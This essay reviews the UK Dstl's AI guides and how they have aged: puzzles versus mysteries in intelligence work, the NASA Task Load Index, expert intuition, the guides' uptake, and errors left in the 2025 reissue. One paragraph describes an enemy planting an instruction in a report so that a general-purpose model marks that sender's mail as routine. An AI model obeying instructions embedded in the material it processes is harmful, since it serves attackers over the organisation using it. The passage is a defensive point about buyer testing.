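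### Puzzles, mysteries and data

The 2023 guide is about bringing AI into intelligence analysis, which Dstl defines as trying to find things out about the world in order to decide what to do next. Someone testing the drone can go and see whether there was a lorry on the road, but an intelligence analyst may wait years to find out whether an assessment was right, and may never find out.

Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have definite answers that new information can supply, from mysteries, which do not, a distinction taken from Gregory Treverton's Smithsonian magazine essay *Risks and Riddles* (2007). The answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can only identify the important ones and judge how they might combine. Dstl's example of a mystery is a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Its example of a puzzle is where the enemy will attack.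 Troops might work this out from tanks and radio transmissions, but by Treverton's test it is partly a mystery too, since the enemy may not have decided. The current location of the enemy's tanks would be a clearer example of a puzzle.

Analysts need AI because satellites, drones, intercepted signals and public sources now provide so much material that it would take millions of people to go through it. But Dstl warns against assuming that processing data turns them into knowledge. UK defence often uses a pyramid with data at the bottom and information, knowledge and wisdom above. Dstl finds it misleading because it does not explain how each level is turned into the next, and because data about people have a context before anybody processes them.

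Crime figures are Dstl's best example. An officer on the beat decides whether to record an offence or give a verbal warning, and the surroundings may affect that decision. Officers also use their influence and local knowledge, often rightly, to prevent crimes without producing any data. The figures therefore reflect what the police did as well as what offenders did, and targets can distort them further. They contain little information about prevented crime and are a poor basis for predicting "naturally occurring" crime or explaining its causes.

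Suppose two districts each have 100 offences, but officers record 80 in the first and 40 in the second (invented figures). A model trained on these records would predict twice as much crime in the first district. If the police then sent more patrols there, they might record still more offences, which would seem to confirm the prediction. Cleaning the data would not help, because every record could be accurate, so somebody has to ask how the officers came to record the offences they did.

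The same concern complicates the assurance guide's advice to compare several people's labels. Dstl now warns that some businesses pay workers tiny sums to label pictures and check each worker against the majority, which can create an echo chamber. Comparing labels helps to catch careless mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that the labellers share.

### Analysts and machines

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and machines each do what they are good at. Dstl first tried controlled experiments to find out whether AI was helping analysts, but found the experiments less useful than it had hoped. In such experiments, researchers can measure how quickly and correctly analysts answer, the words they use, their heart rate, and how demanding they find the task.

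One reason is that nobody knows what would have happened if the analyst or commander had chosen differently. Another is that getting permission takes a long time and few military staff are free to take part, so even a promising result would be weak evidence. For example, if each of six analysts were equally likely to do better with or without AI, at least five would do better with it about 11% of the time by chance. Laboratory tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones.

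Dstl therefore turned to naturalistic decision-making, a school of research on how people decide under pressure in real conditions, where the situation and even the goals keep changing. One of its theories, recognition-primed decision-making, describes how experienced firefighters, surgeons and racing drivers choose quickly. They recognise a situation as similar to one they have met before, imagine what would happen if they acted as they did then, and act if it seems likely to work, rather than listing options and assigning a probability to each. Dstl thinks AI for intelligence work should take account of this way of thinking. Some analysts told Dstl that working with existing systems felt like babysitting a narrow-minded genius.

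Dstl draws eight principles from its work:

1. **Teach analysts to help themselves.** The people who use a system should help to decide how to evaluate it.
2. **Start your knowledge work.** Ask what you want to find out, who has an interest in the answer, how the data came about and what could make the process fail.
3. **Talk to systems experts.** New software often sits on top of old, and sometimes nobody knows how the parts are related.
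4. **Define the taskflow.** Study the cues, expectations and decision points behind analysts' judgements, if possible before the AI arrives.
5. **Understand research ethics.** A study of people at work may need approval from several organisations, so begin early.
6. **Use the NASA Task Load Index.** This questionnaire gives a rough measure of how demanding people find their work.
7. **Consider trust and transparency.** AI may cut a decision from weeks to minutes, but analysts lose some of that time if they have to work out why it gave its answer. Dstl says that untrusted systems worth millions of pounds lie in dark cupboards around the world.
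8. **Experiment in naturalistic settings.** Give the system to real users with messy problems, get their feedback, and try again.

The Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is the most specific tool on the list. In its standard form, people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight. Here are invented answers from an analyst before and after the introduction of AI:

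| Scale | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 70 | 40 |
| Frustration | 3 | 40 | 80 |
| Effort | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives an overall workload of 63 before and 57 after. Frustration has doubled, however, so the separate scales are worth checking too. Dstl recommends repeating the questionnaire as people learn the system, and assuring them that nobody is judging their performance. The index is cheap and suits intelligence work because it doesn't require a known right answer. This also means it cannot show whether the analysis has improved, since an analyst who accepts everything the machine suggests might report a very light workload.

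### How far to trust intuition

The principles have less evidence behind them than their confident wording suggests. Dstl's team interviewed and observed intelligence experts using old systems and new AI, talked to analysts outside defence, and read widely. The guide does not give the number of people, the questions or any results, so a reader cannot tell whether a principle reflects a common problem or came from a single conversation.

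*An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), by Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, is not cited in Dstl's guide but gives some idea of the scale of published work in this area. It reports interviews of roughly 30 to 45 minutes with six defence intelligence analysts. Sam Hepenstal, the lead author, worked at Dstl. The analysts described recognising familiar patterns and using intuition to fill gaps. Intuition was often only a starting point, as they also made research plans, challenged their first ideas and asked colleagues to review their work.

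Dstl defends expert intuition against a large body of research. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that experts' predictions were wrong more often than those of statistical systems. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later documented systematic errors in intuitive judgement, and Richards Heuer of the CIA promoted structured techniques to help analysts correct them. Dstl accepts that this work identifies the kinds of mistake people make. It objects that the experiments were usually unrealistic and had known right answers, whereas in a real crisis the right answer may be unknowable and people may have only intuition to rely on. It also fears that too much talk of bias will make analysts doubt themselves when they need to act.

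The objection about realism applies better to Kahneman and Tversky's experiments than to Meehl's evidence, much of which concerned real outcomes, such as whether prisoners broke parole. The argument that the right answers are unknowable also counts against intuition, because it means nobody can check whether the experts' intuitions were good. Dstl's example of a soldier who sees an enemy raise a gun is more convincing, since the soldier has no time for a structured technique, but it involves a decision in combat rather than a forecast of foreign policy.

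Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose book on firefighters and other experts Dstl recommends, had already tried to settle this disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They conclude that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Firefighters often meet both conditions, since fires follow physical laws and a wrong guess soon becomes obvious, but someone forecasting foreign policy ten years ahead meets neither very well. The analysts in the study by Hepenstal and others learned largely from experience, colleagues and customers, who can say whether a report is clear and useful long before anyone knows whether it is correct.

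By this test, intuition deserves more trust on familiar puzzles with quick feedback than on mysteries, where Dstl thinks it is most needed. Dstl recommends balancing intuition with structured reasoning but gives no rule for weighing the two. Analysts could get some of the missing feedback by writing down dated forecasts with probabilities, made with and without the AI's help, and checking them later. Within months, this could show whose judgement was better on questions about the next few weeks, though it would not resolve a question about the next decade.

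## Who has used the guides, and how well they have aged

Dstl released *Building Blocks* under the Open Government Licence, so anyone may copy and adapt it with an acknowledgement. It is unclear how many people have done so, or how many have read any of the four AI guides. Most of the public evidence of use is weak. A catalogue entry shows only that somebody thought a guide worth listing, and someone who cites a guide may have used only a definition from it.

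### From catalogue entries to a working method

Knowledge Hub, a website where people in public services share documents, added a link to Dstl's intelligence guide on 29 February 2024. The NHS Learning Hub, an online library of training material for health staff, added Dstl's *Building Blocks* on 11 June. The guides have therefore spread beyond defence, which makes sense because a hospital buying software to read X-rays also has to ask where the data came from and who will maintain the system. But the NHS entry has no ratings, and it wrongly shows a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, which the guide's Open Government Licence allows.

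The easiest citations to find are Dstl's own. The assurance guide takes its definitions of AI and autonomy from the two earlier books. The intelligence guide bases its definition of AI on the first of those books, adding "tools" and "technologies" to the original "theories and techniques". This reuse keeps the series consistent but gives little indication of whether anyone else accepts the definitions.

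There is better evidence that people have used the nine building blocks as a method. Stockel (2023), in *Progress and challenges in Defence R&D for operational Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, presented a Common Maturity Framework "anchored in the Autonomy Building Blocks". Pete Stockel led Dstl's technology strategy for robotics and autonomous systems, and his slides apply the framework to uncrewed systems at sea. It groups the nine blocks under six headings, adds payloads and interoperability, and lists six factors under each heading:

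| Heading | Some of its factors |
|---|---|
| Advantage | User needs, cost, scalability |
| Consent and confidence | Law and regulation, trust, survivability |
| Platforms and payloads | Power and endurance, navigation, reliability |
| Data and algorithms | Data quality, availability and access |
| Integration and interoperability | Communications, human-autonomy teaming, working with allies |
| Expertise and enterprise | Training, ethics, acquisition |

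The framework also has stages, which *Building Blocks* lacks. In the first, concept research, the team asks what the system can do. A "minimum viable product" has to do the job, a "minimum viable capability" has to be useful, and a "war winning capability" has to threaten an enemy. Stockel accepts that a team cannot tackle everything at once, but asks whether it has recorded what it is leaving out, who will deal with it and when. In the invented example, the reconnaissance drone team could hold its first trials on a sunny range and ignore the risk that an enemy will detect the radio, provided it recorded who would take up the problem before the drone went near a real patrol.

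This improves on a list that gives every question the same weight, but it sets no pass marks, and Stockel calls it a "structured discussion handrail". Both it and Meers's report in 2020 that five groups were using the blocks came from inside Dstl, and neither is evidence that an outside organisation adopted the method or that projects went better because of it.

### What the Ministry of Defence made compulsory

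The guides' influence on policy is harder to establish. The ministry's later documents address many of the same concerns, including human control, bias and reliability, but these were common in safety engineering and AI ethics well before 2020. Definitions of autonomy are fairly easy to compare, and the ministry departed from Dstl's in both its 2022 strategy and its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936.

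The directive is binding, whereas Dstl only asks questions. Suppose the drone team discovers that its model often labels civilian vans as military. *Building Blocks* would have prompted the team to look for the problem, but the team could note it and carry on. Under JSP 936, the project's risk rating determines who can accept the risk, so a team manager cannot accept a critical risk on the ministry's behalf. The directive's rules on human control and on halting a harmful project are also obligations.

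The Biscuit Books may still be useful to someone who has to follow the directive. An approver can judge the risk from the vans only if somebody thought to count them, and Dstl's questions about data and users are an easy way to find out what to count.

### The 2025 reissue

Dstl's *Updates* (2025), the change log for the web version of the first guide, lists nine new sections, dated only by year. The sections are new as web pages, but nearly all of their text dates from 2019 or 2020. Dstl's *Summary* still credits the *AI Micropedia* of 2019 as a source, and none of the nine sections is about generative AI (models that produce text, images or other material).

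Most of the changes concern style. "One main task" became "1 main task", and "i.e." often became "for example", which sometimes alters the meaning. Torres Torres and colleagues had explained that a problem is binary if it has two classes. Dstl's *Measuring success* now gives two classes as only an example of a binary problem, which wrongly implies that a binary problem could have more. An editor also removed many capital letters, including the one in the name of Data, the android from *Star Trek*.

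This editing left the substantive errors in place. Dstl still says that recall penalises false positives. Dstl's *Introduction* still describes the 2019 survey of start-ups as recent and wrongly gives the share that used AI as 40%. Computing's *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI* gave the correct figure directly under its headline.

A difference in definitions does not justify the figure either. According to HEC Paris, the survey counted as AI any computer systems that can perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, which is almost exactly the primer's definition. The business school also reported that start-ups labelled as AI companies could attract between 15% and 50% more funding than other technology firms, which would have been a better reason to be wary of the label than a reversed statistic.

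The largest omission is in Dstl's *Machine learning methods*, which lists the same 31 methods as in 2019 and leaves out the transformer, the design behind large language models. Leaving it off an admittedly incomplete list was excusable in 2019, when the transformer was two years old, but by 2025 it was the basis of ChatGPT and its main rivals.

For sequences such as speech, Dstl instead recommends recurrent networks, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory as it goes, with "gates" that control what enters the memory, what stays and what comes out. In the sentence "The lorry that the patrol reported on Tuesday was empty", it has to keep "lorry" in memory for seven more words before it reaches "empty". A transformer can connect the two words directly. When it processes "empty", it gives each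 earlier word a weight and draws most on those with the highest weights. It can also process all the words of a training text in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

Dstl's *Machine learning* lists text generation, along with colouring old images, among the problems where machine learning "is starting to be explored". That was a fair description in 2019, but chatbots are now in common use, and a reader in 2026 would reasonably wonder what else in the guide is out of date.

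The rest of government responded to the same change by updating its guidance. The UK Government (2025) published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* on 10 February 2025, with contributions from many departments. According to the Government Digital Service (GDS), the playbook began in January 2024 as a framework for generative AI, and officials then expanded it to cover all current forms of AI. A companion series, AI Insights, covers topics that the playbook leaves out. Dstl had a smaller task and presumably fewer people to do it. But nine separate web pages are easier to correct than a printed booklet, and adding a page on generative AI would have made the reissue far more useful.

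### How generative AI changes the advice

A new page would also have had to revise some of the old advice. Dstl's *Limitations* says that most models learn from large sets of examples that people have labelled. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label every sentence first. Developers usually add training based on people's ratings and other feedback.

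General-purpose models weaken Dstl's warning that machine learning may not suit a customer with little data. Dstl mentions "low-shot" learning, in which a model learns a class from perhaps 20 examples or fewer, but says the results fall short of those from networks trained on millions. Today a customer can describe a task to a general-purpose model, add a few examples, and often get useful results the same day, because the developer has already done the large-scale training.

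The customer still needs data for testing, though. Suppose the army wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model mislabels no more than one civilian van in a hundred. If the true rate were exactly one in a hundred, the chance of the model labelling *n* independent test pictures without a mistake would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 pictures. Labelling twenty pictures correctly would show very little, since a model that was wrong about one van in eight would still have a 7% chance of doing so.

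Measurement is also harder when the output is prose. Dstl covers ways of scoring a category, a number or an area of an image. For an area, it gives the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between the machine's answer and the right one by the total area they cover. An intelligence report has no single correct summary to compare the machine's with. Precision and recall can still help if somebody breaks the summary into statements. If the report supports eight out of ten statements, precision is 0.8. If the report contains 16 important points and those eight statements each cover a different one, recall is 0.5. But a person has to decide which points are important, and two analysts may well disagree.

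Dstl's everyday examples of failure have aged more worryingly, because they are all mistakes that users soon notice. The examples are voice assistants that misheard, recommendations for films the reader did not want to watch, and bank chatbots that could not answer the reader's questions. A language model may give a fluent answer containing an invented fact or reference, which is hard to notice for someone who asked because they did not know the answer. A reader who had learned about AI's limits from the bank's chatbot might take a well-written paragraph as a sign that the machine had understood the question.

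### Is all AI still narrow?

Dstl's *Artificial intelligence* still says that "All AI Systems that currently exist have narrow AI", which it defines as AI focused on one main task. This is now false, because a single general-purpose model can translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph. Alexa, which Dstl uses as an example, is also no longer a good example of a machine with a short, fixed list of operations, since Amazon announced Alexa+, a version based on large language models, in February 2025.

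That does not mean these models have what Dstl calls general intelligence. They perform many tasks, but Dstl also requires that a system be aware of what it is doing, and it is disputed whether any of them is. They can adapt to new information within a conversation, but most do not permanently learn from it unless someone trains them further or gives them a store of notes. The two categories therefore do not cover the AI that most people now use. Meers's "broad AI", the middle category he suggested around 2022, fits it much better.

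The mistake matters to buyers because a model that can do many things can also do things they did not buy it for. A narrow classifier that sorts reports into "urgent" and "routine" can mislabel a report, but it can do little else. A general-purpose model doing the same job may follow an instruction in a report to mark everything from a certain sender as routine. An enemy who knows this could write such an instruction. If the model can also send emails or run programs, the damage could spread well beyond sorting. Buyers therefore have to test for behaviour unrelated to the task in the contract, but they have no reason to do so if they believe that all AI is narrow.

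Dstl's definition of autonomy has held up better than its account of narrow AI. The definition was an awkward fit for a spam filter in 2020, but it describes an AI agent well. An agent receives a goal, such as finding and repairing a software fault, and chooses its own steps towards it.

### Still a black box

The primer's bluntest claim, that nobody knows what a trained network is doing, has largely held up, but its account of the research is out of date. Dstl still says that explainable AI can at best identify the pixels behind an answer. Researchers can now find patterns of activity inside a language model that correspond to particular concepts, and can change the model's answers by strengthening or weakening those patterns. This is far more informative than identifying pixels, but it explains only part of what a large model does. Nobody can yet read through such a model and certify its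 behaviour, as an engineer might with a short conventional program.

Unlike an image classifier of 2019, which gave only a label, a general-purpose model will readily give reasons for its answer if asked. This creates a new way to be misled, because the reasons may sound convincing without being what produced the answer. If the model's stated reason for identifying a vehicle as a troop carrier is its long bonnet, a tester can cover the bonnet in the picture and ask again. If the answer does not change, the bonnet was probably not the main reason. Such tests are slow and cover one picture at a time, but they provide evidence about what produced the answer that the model's own explanation cannot.

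Dstl's distinction between finding kittens and controlling an aircraft is as useful in 2026 as it was in 2019, though the same model may now do both kinds of job. A buyer has to ask how much understanding each use requires, because one answer won't cover every use of the model.

### Driverless cars

In the 2021 assurance guide, Dstl said that "we don't routinely see autonomous vehicles on our roads", and blamed this largely on a lack of confidence in how they would behave. The observation no longer holds worldwide. By 2025, Waymo was selling rides in driverless cars in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco, and so was Baidu in Wuhan and other Chinese cities.

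Dstl was presumably writing about British roads, where change has been slower. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 to provide a legal framework for self-driving vehicles. In June 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots could start from spring 2026, with the full framework to follow in the second half of 2027.

The taxis tend to support Dstl's explanation, even though they made its example out of date. The companies first restricted the service to areas they had mapped and tested, rather than building a car that could go anywhere, and kept staff on hand to advise a car that got stuck. In the assurance guide's terms, they shrank the operational domain until they could collect enough evidence about it, then gradually enlarged it. This is harder for the armed forces, who cannot choose to fight only in places they have mapped and whose enemies may tamper with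 the road signs.

### Training data out of sight

Dstl's *Data science* treats data as raw material that the project team collects and prepares. Torres Torres and colleagues advise the team to explore the data with histograms and scatter plots, and to find out how the collection method may have biased it. A near-infrared camera, for instance, makes vegetation stand out more than other objects. A team that trains its own drone model can and should still follow this advice.

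Somebody buying a general-purpose model often cannot examine its training data. Many developers reveal little about it, to protect trade secrets or avoid copyright disputes. Full disclosure would only partly help, because nobody could read that much text. Of the four claims, the assumption that users can examine the data has aged worst, and much of the guides' advice on bias depends on it. *Building Blocks* asks whether anyone still understands the data. With a bought-in model, someone at the supplier may understand it but not be allowed to discuss it.

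The primer's rule about keeping training and test data apart is also hard to apply to language models. Dstl compares breaking the rule to getting the same question in the mock exam and the real one. A buyer who tests a language model on published questions cannot tell whether they were in its training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and 80 of them were in the training data. If the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others, the buyer sees only the overall score of 80%, which overstates how well the model will do on new questions by ten percentage points.

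Defence organisations have plenty of material that has never been on the internet. A team could write its test questions from recent internal reports, keep them on its own computers, and run the model there if the supplier permits it. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, the team should at least have a contract that forbids the supplier to train on the questions, and should replace some of them for each new test. The supplier may also update the model without much notice. Dstl's assurance guide advises testing again whenever the algorithm changes, but a buyer can do that only if it knows about the change. Notice of updates is therefore worth negotiating before signing, as is the right to stay on the old version until the new one has passed.
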